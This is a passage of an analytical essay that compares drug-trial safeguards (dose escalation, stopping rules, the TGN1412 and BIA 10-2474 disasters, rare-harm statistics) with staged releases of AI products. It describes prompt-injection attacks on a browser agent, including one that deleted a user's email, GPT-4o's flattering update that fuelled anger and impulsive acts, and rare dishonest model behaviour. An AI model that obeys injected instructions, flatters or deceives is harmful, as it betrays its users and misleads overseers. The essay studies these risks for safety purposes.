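Stopping rules set out when dosing must end. In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing should stop if one person has a serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or if two people in the same group have severe ones. "Serious" describes the outcome, such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, while "severe" describes only intensity, so a severe headache need not be serious. Dosing should also stop if any one person's exposure exceeds the ceiling, even if the group's average is well below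 it. Researchers must not repeat a dose that has triggered a rule against going higher. The investigators in Jesse Gelsinger's trial had a rule of this kind and did not follow it, so the unambiguous rules the agency insists on only help if somebody enforces them.

### The 3+3 design

Cancer researchers accept more harm because their patients are seriously ill and many cancer drugs work only at toxic doses. They often look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, an approach the European agency considers inappropriate for healthy volunteers.

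The traditional method is the 3+3 design. Three patients take the same dose, and doctors watch for side effects bad enough to rule out a higher dose. If no patient has such a side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If two or three do, the researchers stop raising the dose. If exactly one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect.

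Suppose a dose harms 25% of the people who take it. The chance that three patients all escape harm is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.422. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75, which also happens to be 0.422. In that case the next three must all escape harm, and the chance of that is again 0.422. The total chance of moving up is therefore 0.422 + 0.422 × 0.422, or about 60%. The same calculation gives these results for other doses:

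| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The design usually keeps a trial from going past a dose that harms half of patients, but it is unreliable when the rate of harm is moderate. If three successive doses harm 10%, 25% and 40% of patients, the trial has about a one in six chance of going past all three. Researchers will also stop too soon about one time in eleven at a dose that harms only 10% of patients, and later patients may then get a weaker treatment than they could have tolerated.

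Model-based designs make better use of each patient's results. In the continual reassessment method, which statisticians proposed in 1990, researchers choose a target, such as the dose that harms 25% of patients, and draw a provisional curve of harm against dose. After each patient or small group, they redraw the curve using all the results so far and give the next patient the dose that now looks closest to the target. The 3+3 design has no explicit target and doesn't use results from earlier doses. In simulations, model-based designs generally find the right dose more often and treat more patients near it. However, these designs need a statistician throughout the trial, and a bad provisional curve could lead researchers to raise the dose too quickly, so they usually forbid skipping a level.

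### What counts as a dose of AI

All these methods assume that more of a drug does at least as much harm as less of it. A safe result at 10 milligrams is then good evidence that 5 milligrams is safe, and some evidence about 12. An AI developer can increase capability, autonomy, permissions, length of use or the number of users, but cannot assume that more of any of these does at least as much harm as less.

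Capability is the most obvious equivalent of dose, but a drug company chooses its next dose, whereas an AI developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, and suggested avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. This resembles limiting the increase between doses, but it is hard to do when nobody can reliably predict the size of the jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, however, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" abilities at that level in its next model, Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI confirmed them on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

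More capability can also reduce some harms. In November 2025, Anthropic tested how often attackers could take control of its models with instructions hidden in web pages. When the models had no extra safeguards, the attackers succeeded 13.8% of the time against the older Sonnet 4 and 8.0% against the newer and stronger Opus 4.5.

Users can raise a frontier system's capability themselves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what such a system can do depends on its context, the wording of requests, and the tools and other software connected to it. A customer who gives a chatbot access to a company database and lets it run overnight has, in effect, raised the dose without asking the developer. A trial volunteer may secretly take a second drug, but connecting new tools to a model is normal and often encouraged.

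Autonomy is how much a system does without human approval. A system that rarely needs approval can do more damage before anyone notices, but a person who has to approve a hundred actions may stop reading the requests. Requiring approval for only the three riskiest actions could therefore be safer than requiring it for all hundred.

The harm an assistant can do depends on how its permissions combine. An assistant that can both read and send email can forward confidential messages to a stranger, which it couldn't easily do with either permission alone. Adding a single permission can therefore sharply increase the potential harm. The number of permissions is also a poor measure of risk, since access to one bank account is more dangerous than access to a hundred news sites.

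Length of use most closely matches repeated dosing, because dependence on a chatbot can build up over weeks. But users decide how long they spend with it, and experience can lower or raise the risk. After six months, one engineer may be better at spotting the model's mistakes, while another may have stopped checking for them.

In a drug trial, a participant who takes 5 milligrams gets the same dose whether the trial enrolls ten people or a thousand. With AI, though, adding users can make each one less safe, because criminals have more reason to set traps for a product that many people use.

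These five quantities cannot be combined into a single scale. Nobody can say whether a strong model that a million people use only to read documents is a higher or lower dose than a weak model with access to a thousand people's bank accounts. Neither the 3+3 design nor a model-based design can work unless doses can be ranked from lower to higher. A developer can still learn by raising one quantity at a time while holding the others steady, though even then harm may rise in jumps.

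### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic published enough about its release of Claude for Chrome to compare it with a trial. The product, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets the model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read a fake security team email with instructions to delete messages, and it deleted the user's email without checking.

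Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude for Chrome first. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company also ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four types of browser-specific attack, such as form fields that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic ran all these tests in a mode where Claude mostly acts without asking, so pilot users who kept the normal confirmation requests had some additional protection.

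The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic blocked Claude from some high-risk categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. It looked for testers whose computers were not set up for safety-critical or sensitive work, and advised them not to use the extension on sites that involved financial, legal or medical information. The later steps come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025):

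| Date in 2025 | Who had access | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September | All Max subscribers on the waiting list | New default model, Sonnet 4.5; work across several tabs |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Choice of models, including Opus 4.5; scheduled tasks; whole plans carried out after a single approval |
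| 18 December | All paying subscribers | Link to the coding tool Claude Code; controls for company administrators |

The rollout resembled a drug trial in several ways. Anthropic started with a small group, screened out some people who had more to lose, set limits on use, and widened access in stages. It also improved the safeguards between late August and late November. The November tests used an automated attacker that could make 100 attempts in each setting. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Anthropic said these improvements had informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers, but acknowledged that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk".

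Drug researchers normally give the next group more of the same drug so that they can interpret the result, but Anthropic changed several things at once. Each time it admitted more people, it also gave the agent new powers, and on two of those dates it introduced a new model. If harm had increased after 24 November, the company would have struggled to tell whether the new users, the scheduled tasks, the single approval or Opus 4.5 had caused it.

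The evidence for increasing exposure also differed from that in a drug trial, where researchers raise a dose because of what happened to the people who took the last one. Anthropic said it would use the pilot to find unsafe behaviour and new kinds of attack, but the figures it published when it widened access came from simulated attacks, not from what happened to users. This is understandable, since attacks may be rare among 1,000 people and a simulation can produce thousands of them. But the result depends on how good the simulated attackers are.

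When Anthropic made the extension generally available in 2026, it retired its original test because no attack on it still succeeded against the newest models. It switched to stronger attacks collected by professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 on this harder test succeeded, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the exact gap between 1.4% and 16.7% means little. Still, Anthropic had widened access on the basis of a test that made the product look much safer than it was against skilled attackers. With the 2026 safeguards, no attack on the harder test succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

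Anthropic also skipped the equivalent of a very low starting dose, which should do almost nothing. The first pilot users got an agent that could already click, type and send. Anthropic could have begun with a version that only read pages and answered questions about them, which users would have found dull, and then added clicking, typing and sending one at a time.

Anthropic instead relaxed one of its main controls at the end. Since general availability, the agent can approve its own actions if a separate checking system judges them safe and consistent with the user's request. This may be an improvement because, as noted above, some people stop reading approval requests. In a trial plan, though, the change would count as a new treatment, and researchers would test it on a small group first.

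### Company stopping rules

An AI company's safety framework is the closest thing it has to a trial plan. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This was a stopping rule because it fixed a condition and a consequence in advance, although the company could always rewrite it.

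In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and moved away from its firm commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies heavily on a roadmap of safety goals and on published risk reports, some of which outsiders review. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent its public mission, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers since April. This resembles the European agency's advice to consider putting independent experts on the group that decides about doses. But in a trial that group must put its conclusions in writing before anyone gets the next dose, while an outside review of a risk report does not necessarily delay anything.

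In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work over Astra's possible abilities, and later that month it began rewriting its own framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Tightening safeguards after a warning is sensible, and drug researchers do it too. But they need outside approval for a substantial change, whereas OpenAI can approve its own, including any that would loosen the rules.

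OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic halt is very close to a medical stopping rule, because a specified event triggers it without debate about what to do next. It protects against accidents during training, so a developer would still need separate rules for a customer release that is going wrong.

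Those rules would need different thresholds from the medical ones. One serious reaction among six people who took a drug is alarming, but a developer may learn very little from one serious incident among 10,000 users, and a company that stopped for every such incident might never release anything. For a browser agent, a developer could promise to admit no new users if confirmed attacks affected more than a stated share of existing users in any week, and to switch off a function after a single catastrophic failure, such as an attacker using the agent to empty someone's bank account. The developer should publish these thresholds before the pilot starts, when it does not yet know which ones would interfere with its plans.

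Unlike drug researchers, who cannot make a drug less toxic halfway through a trial, AI developers can fix a fault and try again at the same level of exposure. But the repaired version is a slightly different product, so safe results from the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A stronger model can also help its developer build an even stronger one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on this process. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially.

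Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though it may lengthen this later. It also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This delay resembles a trial's review between doses more closely than the 14-day wait does, because its length depends on what the company finds. But Anthropic alone will judge whether its progress is satisfactory.

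The waits might not slow AI development by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. In their analysis, the effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain.

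Researchers in a drug trial use an observation period to see what happens to someone who has already taken the drug, not to slow development, and they base its length on how the drug behaves. A round number such as 14 or 60 days for an AI system has no comparable basis. Developers could more easily justify a waiting period if they recorded how long serious faults in earlier models took to appear and set its length accordingly.

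A company also learns little from a wait if nobody is using the model for real work, as Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Amodei's proposal restricts one use of a new model, so staff could still try it on other work under close monitoring. A company would probably learn more from two weeks of that than from three months with the model switched off. The proposal already lets an agency lengthen the wait. Legislators could adopt the other half of the European rule and let a company shorten the wait only with outside approval.

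## What a small first group can and cannot reveal

Researchers who wait between doses learn only about the people who have already taken the drug, and the first group may include just six. In a group that small, researchers will reliably see a harm that appears quickly and affects nearly everyone, but they will usually miss one that is slow or rare. They can also misread what they see.

### TGN1412: seven infusions too soon

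The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It stimulated T cells, which help direct the immune system, without the signal that normally activates them. On 13 March 2006 a contractor, Parexel, ran the drug's first human trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy young men received the drug and two received salt water.

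The doctors who treated the six men reported that each had received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, 2006). Headaches and back pain began after about an hour. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, because their immune cells had released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, a reaction known as a cytokine storm. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. According to *Living in LALA land?*, some suffered permanent injury.

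The starting dose was far too high. TeGenero had based it on the dose that did not harm animals. A British expert group later calculated that this dose would have occupied 86% to 91% of the drug's targets on T cells. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports a lower figure from laboratory measurements, about 45% to 80%, but even that is high for a first dose that was supposed to have almost no effect.

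A two-hour wait after the first man's dose would probably have spared the other five men who were injured. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that the first man received the drug at 8:00, the second got salt water, and five more got the drug between 8:20 and 9:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each infusion. Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the intervals, although an immunologist had told the committee, in a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, that a cytokine storm was unlikely but possible. The volunteers' information sheet said that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

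The expert group, led by Gordon Duff, recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). From May 2006 the British regulator required extra expert advice before approving a first trial of any antibody. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007.

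A larger first group would have injured more people without revealing anything more about TGN1412. Giving the drug to one volunteer and waiting would have been enough to show the danger.

### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474 mainly for nerve pain. Its contractor, Biotrial, began the first human trial in Rennes, France, in July 2015. The trial was at first far more cautious than the one in London. The starting dose was 0.25 milligrams, about a four-hundredth of the dose that animal studies suggested was safe for people, and one volunteer took it a day before the rest of the group. By the end of the year, 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm, some in single doses of up to 100 milligrams and others in daily doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days.

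ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by independent experts for the French drug regulator, describes what happened to six volunteers who started taking 50 milligrams a day on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one man went to hospital in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. The man in hospital died, and four of the other five also developed neurological symptoms. Two of those four still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

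Nobody knows whether the sixth dose made the others worse. But the decision to give it was wrong given what Biotrial knew that morning, and French government inspectors counted it among three major failings. Biotrial had also not told the other volunteers about the man in hospital, so they could not give informed consent to continue, and it did not inform the regulator until 14 January (Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs*, 2016).

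The trial plan made it too easy to continue. It called for a halt if four of the eight people in a group, two of whom were taking a placebo, had severe reactions. It also raised the daily dose from 20 to 50 milligrams, a bigger jump than the doubling used at lower, safer doses. When the 50-milligram group started, the researchers had blood measurements only from groups taking up to 10 milligrams. Tests on volunteers had shown that 5 milligrams blocked the drug's target almost completely, so a tenfold higher dose could add little benefit but made the drug more likely to act on other targets.

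The regulator's experts thought the most likely explanation was that the drug gradually built up in the brain and attached to the wrong proteins. Rocha, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, dispute the build-up. They report that the amount of the drug in the blood less than doubled over ten days of dosing, and that they saw no warning signs in the earlier groups. Most of these researchers work for Bial, which would benefit if the harm was judged unforeseeable, and blood levels do not show what happened in the brain. However, the regulator's experts also found no sign of serious toxicity in the earlier groups.

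Their data show how hard it is to interpret results from six people. Among volunteers who took the drug daily, one of six reported a side effect at 2.5 milligrams, one of six at 5, three of six at 10 and four of six at 20. None of the ten on placebo did. The complaints, which included colds, headaches and sciatica, were nearly all mild and had little in common, though the increase at higher doses looks like a warning. In the single-dose part of the trial, six of 16 people on placebo had reported side effects, so the count of zero among ten may have been luck. Rocha and colleagues judged the drug an unlikely cause, and a reviewer looking at the same figures before the accident could reasonably have agreed.

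Starting one volunteer a day ahead of the others, as Biotrial had done with the very first dose, would not have revealed this harm either, because the head start would have had to be about a week. ANSM's experts recommended staggering repeated doses as well as single ones, and adjusting later doses based on the earlier volunteers' results. The French health minister adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations, and the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in response to the accident.

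### Fialuridine: deaths that looked like the disease

Fialuridine was a treatment for hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health were giving 15 patients either 0.1 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day in a phase II trial planned to last 24 weeks. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* reports that four earlier trials had found no toxicity.

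In the thirteenth week, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the trial in June, but the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. Seven of the 15 patients developed liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks of treatment. Five died, and the other two survived only because of liver transplants (*Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction*).

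Fialuridine interferes with the enzyme that copies DNA inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The harm was delayed because a liver cell can keep working for weeks as the amount of that DNA falls. Studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had not predicted the damage, and earlier patients had taken the drug for only two to four weeks.

*2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 people took the earlier short courses without apparent liver damage, but that within six months three had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Hepatitis B can itself destroy the liver, so it was an obvious explanation for the deaths. Investigators reexamined them only after the 1993 trial, and then suspected delayed poisoning.

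The investigators in Jesse Gelsinger's trial feared making this mistake if they enrolled dying babies. Four deaths among 67 people is about 6%, which means little without knowing how many similar patients would have died without the drug. The earlier trials had produced the evidence, but nobody had set up the comparison needed to interpret it.

The US Food and Drug Administration responded by proposing stricter rules for reporting deaths and serious reactions during trials. Fialuridine also became a standard test for laboratory methods. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, researchers gave a very high dose to mice whose livers were mostly human cells. These mice were visibly ill by the third day, while ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks. With a better laboratory model, researchers could therefore have found the harm within days, whereas it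 took months to appear in patients.

### How often healthy volunteers come to serious harm

These trials are famous partly because such disasters are rare. Fisher and Walker report that pooled studies have found healthy-volunteer trials relatively safe, with mostly mild and short-lived harms. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published one of the largest such analyses, in the medical journal BMJ. It covered 394 phase I trials that Pfizer had run at its own units. The 11,028 people who took a study drug had 34 serious adverse events, a rate of about 0.3%. Nobody died or had a life-threatening reaction.

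The analysis is limited because it covers one large company with experienced staff, and because many phase I trials test drugs that people have taken before. It also doesn't establish the risk for people who enrol repeatedly. Fisher and Walker point out that little is known about this risk because committees assess one study at a time.

An average can also mislead when a new product differs from the old ones. After the London disaster, commentators reassured the public by pointing to the good record of first-in-human trials. The Royal Statistical Society noted that this record came mainly from chemical drugs and was weak evidence about the safety of antibodies. Similarly, *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of people have taken other drugs that block the same target as BIA 10-2474 without comparable harm, because the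 danger was peculiar to that molecule. A developer that cites its previous model's good record as reassurance about a new one is making the same kind of argument as the commentators.

In drug trials, serious harm also tends to cluster. Imagine 1,000 trials with six people each, in which 999 drugs are harmless and one injures everybody who takes it. The average risk is 0.1%, but each volunteer faces either almost no risk or near-certain injury, depending on the drug. This is why giving the drug to one person first is valuable, even though testing one person reveals almost nothing about rare side effects.

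### The arithmetic of rare harm

The chance of seeing a harm that strikes a few users at random depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of suffering the harm, and what happens to one user does not affect the others. The chance that one user escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* users escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

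OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A pilot of 1,000 similar users has about an even chance of including no one with these signs in a given week. It would need about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The same formula shows that a clean result proves little. If 20 users have no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a group of 20 would have no incidents about one time in 20. For larger groups, the rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of users.

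| Users | Chance of at least one case if the true rate is 0.07% | Highest plausible rate if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4% | 39% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 84 | 6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.03% |

The row for 84 users matches the number of people who took BIA 10-2474 before the accident. If they had all taken the same dose for the same time, their good results would have ruled out a rate of serious harm much above 3.5%. But they were spread over many doses, and only six took 20 milligrams a day, the highest daily dose before the jump to 50. The figure in the first row applies to that dose, and no result at 20 milligrams could put a limit on the risk at 50.

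Seeing a case is also much easier than showing that the product caused it. Some people become psychotic every week whatever software they use. To find out whether a new model doubles the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, a developer would have to compare it with the old model. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the comparison would need about 34,000 users in each group, far more than a preview for a few trusted partners would include.

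A small group is much better at revealing faults that are rare per response than faults that are rare per person. If 1,000 users each get 100 responses a day for a month, the model produces 3 million responses. A fault that occurs twice in a million responses should turn up about six times, provided an automated monitor can recognise it. This helps explain why Anthropic could find very rare dishonest behaviour while only its staff and a few partners were using Claude Mythos Preview. However, a developer may still learn very little from a small group about how the model affects people.

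### Vetting and clustering

Screening a pilot's users makes the pilot safer but also makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose the rate of some harm is 0.07% among the public, and screening removes nine out of ten people at risk. The rate in the pilot falls to 0.007%. With 4,300 users, the chance of at least one case is then only 26%, compared with 95% for the same number of people from the public, so if nobody comes to harm, the developer has learned mainly that its screening worked.

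A first group may also find more problems than the public would. Security specialists, for example, may find more technical faults because they ask a model to do harder and riskier things than most customers do. A developer therefore has to ask, for each harm, whether the people it chose are more or less likely than the public to suffer it. Applying a single discount to its pilot results cannot correct for bias in both directions.

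People in the same organisation also share settings, tools and habits, so they can't be treated as independent users. Suppose 1,000 users work in 20 companies with 50 people each. Statisticians measure how similar people in the same group are on a scale from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If the similarity is 0.1, the 1,000 users provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate after a clean pilot rises from 0.3% to nearly 2%. If a fault depends entirely on how a company has connected the model to its own software, the pilot is effectively a test of 20 companies, and the limit returns to 14%.

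The formula also assumes that the developer recognises every harm that occurs. If it recognises only half, it needs twice as many users for the same chance of noticing one. A developer that relies on users' reports will miss a larger share of the harms that users are ashamed of or do not connect with the product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that a trial can have many users and still miss a common problem. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, on 29 April and 2 May 2025. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

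The update had pleased the small share of users who tried it and had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought it was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified excessive agreement as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it.

The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and its experts' vague unease. It later described its decision to go with the numbers as "the wrong call".

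The numbers were not fully independent of how OpenAI had trained the model. It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later thought that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. A trial that measures whether users like the answers will tend to favor a model trained on that same goal. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

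OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The release had the same fault as the London trial, where the last man received TGN1412 before anyone could see what it had done to the first. The model reached all users in about one day, but OpenAI needed about three to recognise the problem. If OpenAI had spread the release over two weeks, most users would probably never have used the flattering model.

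The case also resembles Rennes, because in both an organisation had a warning it could not interpret and carried on. Biotrial's mistake was much worse, since a man in hospital is a far stronger warning than a few testers' unease, and waiting a day for his scan would have done almost no harm. OpenAI's testers could not say what was wrong, and a company that held back every update somebody disliked would release very little. A reasonable response would have been to spend a few days finding out what the testers had noticed.

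OpenAI could also undo its mistake in a way that drug researchers cannot. Restoring the old model ended everyone's exposure within about a day, whereas fialuridine kept destroying patients' livers after they stopped taking it. But restoring the old model did not undo whatever people had already done on the newer model's advice. OpenAI did not report how many people had acted on that advice, and it could not have found out from a trial that measured only approval.

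The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to test for excessive agreement, to give more weight to expert testers, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. The first change matters most, because a warning like the testers' could then stop a launch. Early volunteers will help less with excessive agreement, because they are likely to be enthusiasts and may be slow to notice it.

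### What to ask of a pilot

Medical researchers' critique of pilot studies applies to AI with little change. In 2011 Andrew Leon, Lori Davis and Helena Kraemer argued in the Journal of Psychiatric Research that researchers should use a pilot to test whether a larger study is workable, not to judge whether a treatment is safe or effective. A pilot can show whether people will join and stay, and whether staff can follow the plan, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of anything else.

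That is slightly too strict for AI, since a small group can also find faults that occur often, appear quickly and are easy to see. But it is a good rule for reading a developer's announcements. "Our partners reported no serious incidents" means little without the number of users, the length of the pilot, the kind of work they did and the harms somebody was looking for. Along with those details, the developer could also publish the highest rate of harm that its results leave open. If 20 partners reported no incidents, that rate would be 14%, and stating it would be more accurate, though less reassuring, than reporting only "no incidents".

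A short trial will miss harms that take longer to appear, however many people it includes. If fialuridine's researchers had treated 10,000 people for four weeks, they would probably have seen no liver failure during treatment while exposing thousands of people to delayed damage. The four-week study of supported adults proposed earlier for new chatbots would likewise miss dependence that takes six months to develop. Developers should therefore keep following their first users after everyone else has access, because those users have used the system longest and should show slow harms first. But companies replace their models every few months, so researchers would often be measuring the combined effect of several successive models.

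When one of those first users is seriously harmed, the developer should first assume that its system contributed, and then look for evidence that it didn't. This is because the people most at risk from a product are often those whose harm is easiest to explain in some other way. A person who was already depressed may have attempted suicide for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, just as a patient with hepatitis may die of hepatitis rather than the drug being tested.

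Some harms arise only when many people use the same thing. Treating one patient with an antibiotic will not reveal that widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. Similarly, a job candidate wrongly rejected by one employer's screening model can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in the industry use the same model, that candidate may be rejected everywhere. A pilot with one employer would not reveal this. Watching a small group more closely will not uncover such effects, but developers can look for them by simulating wide use or by studying regions where many people already have the system.

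The rejected candidate is also outside the pilot. The employer is the user, and may be pleased with how quickly the model processes applications. The candidate may not know that a model was involved, has no button for reporting a fault, and is not included in the developer's count of people harmed.

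## People exposed without being users, and who decides for them

An employer who tries out a new screening model puts job candidates at risk, though they are bystanders who never joined the trial. Drug trials rarely create this problem, because a drug's initial risk falls mostly on the person who takes it. TGN1412 nearly killed the six men who took it in London but harmed no one else. An AI agent that can send email or change files may harm its user, but it may just as easily harm the user's customers or strangers. A user can read every warning, consent freely, check the model's work and stop at the first sign of trouble, and still expose other people to a risk they know nothing about.

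Most trial protections do little for bystanders. A participant cannot consent on behalf of another adult. Screening excludes volunteers who might be harmed, but not those who might harm others. Stopping rules are based on reactions among participants, because those are the people the researchers examine.

### Medical research that can infect strangers

Medicine does face this problem when a treatment being tested could spread an infection. Surgeons have begun to transplant pig hearts and kidneys into people, and a pig virus could in theory pass from the recipient to family members, nurses and then the public. *Bioethics and xenotransplantation from pig to human* warns that the recipient's contacts might not know they were at risk. Researchers breed and screen the donor pigs to keep viruses out, but *Ethical and legislative advances in xenotransplantation for clinical translation* reports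 that doctors have found a pig virus after a transplant.

The precautions therefore reach people who never joined the trial. US guidance recommends that doctors monitor recipients for life, even if surgeons later remove the organ, according to *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*. Anyone with repeated contact with the recipient's blood or saliva should get counselling and not donate blood or tissue. A recipient's wife may live under restrictions because of a trial that only her husband agreed to.

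Lifelong monitoring also conflicts with a participant's right to withdraw. Some writers propose a "Ulysses contract", in which recipients bind themselves in advance to accept monitoring they may later want to refuse. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* argues that no conflict exists, because recipients need constant medical care anyway, and one who stopped taking anti-rejection drugs would probably die and pose no further risk. But a recipient could still put others at risk by taking the drugs while refusing the virus tests, or could infect somebody before dying.

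In deliberate infection studies, researchers infect volunteers, often to test a vaccine. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that they can reduce the risk to others to near zero by keeping volunteers in a clinic while they are contagious. Researchers can also monitor the surrounding area for the strain they used. Several malaria studies took place in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease, according to *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*. Isolation is hard on the volunteers, but they agreed to it, and it protects neighbours who never agreed to be exposed.

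The risk to bystanders is sometimes the main obstacle to a trial. In 2017 an ethics panel advising US government agencies concluded that it would be premature to infect volunteers with Zika. The virus is usually mild in healthy adults, so the volunteers would have faced little danger. But it can spread through sex and damage a foetus, so a volunteer might have infected a partner and harmed her pregnancy.

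### What researchers owe to bystanders

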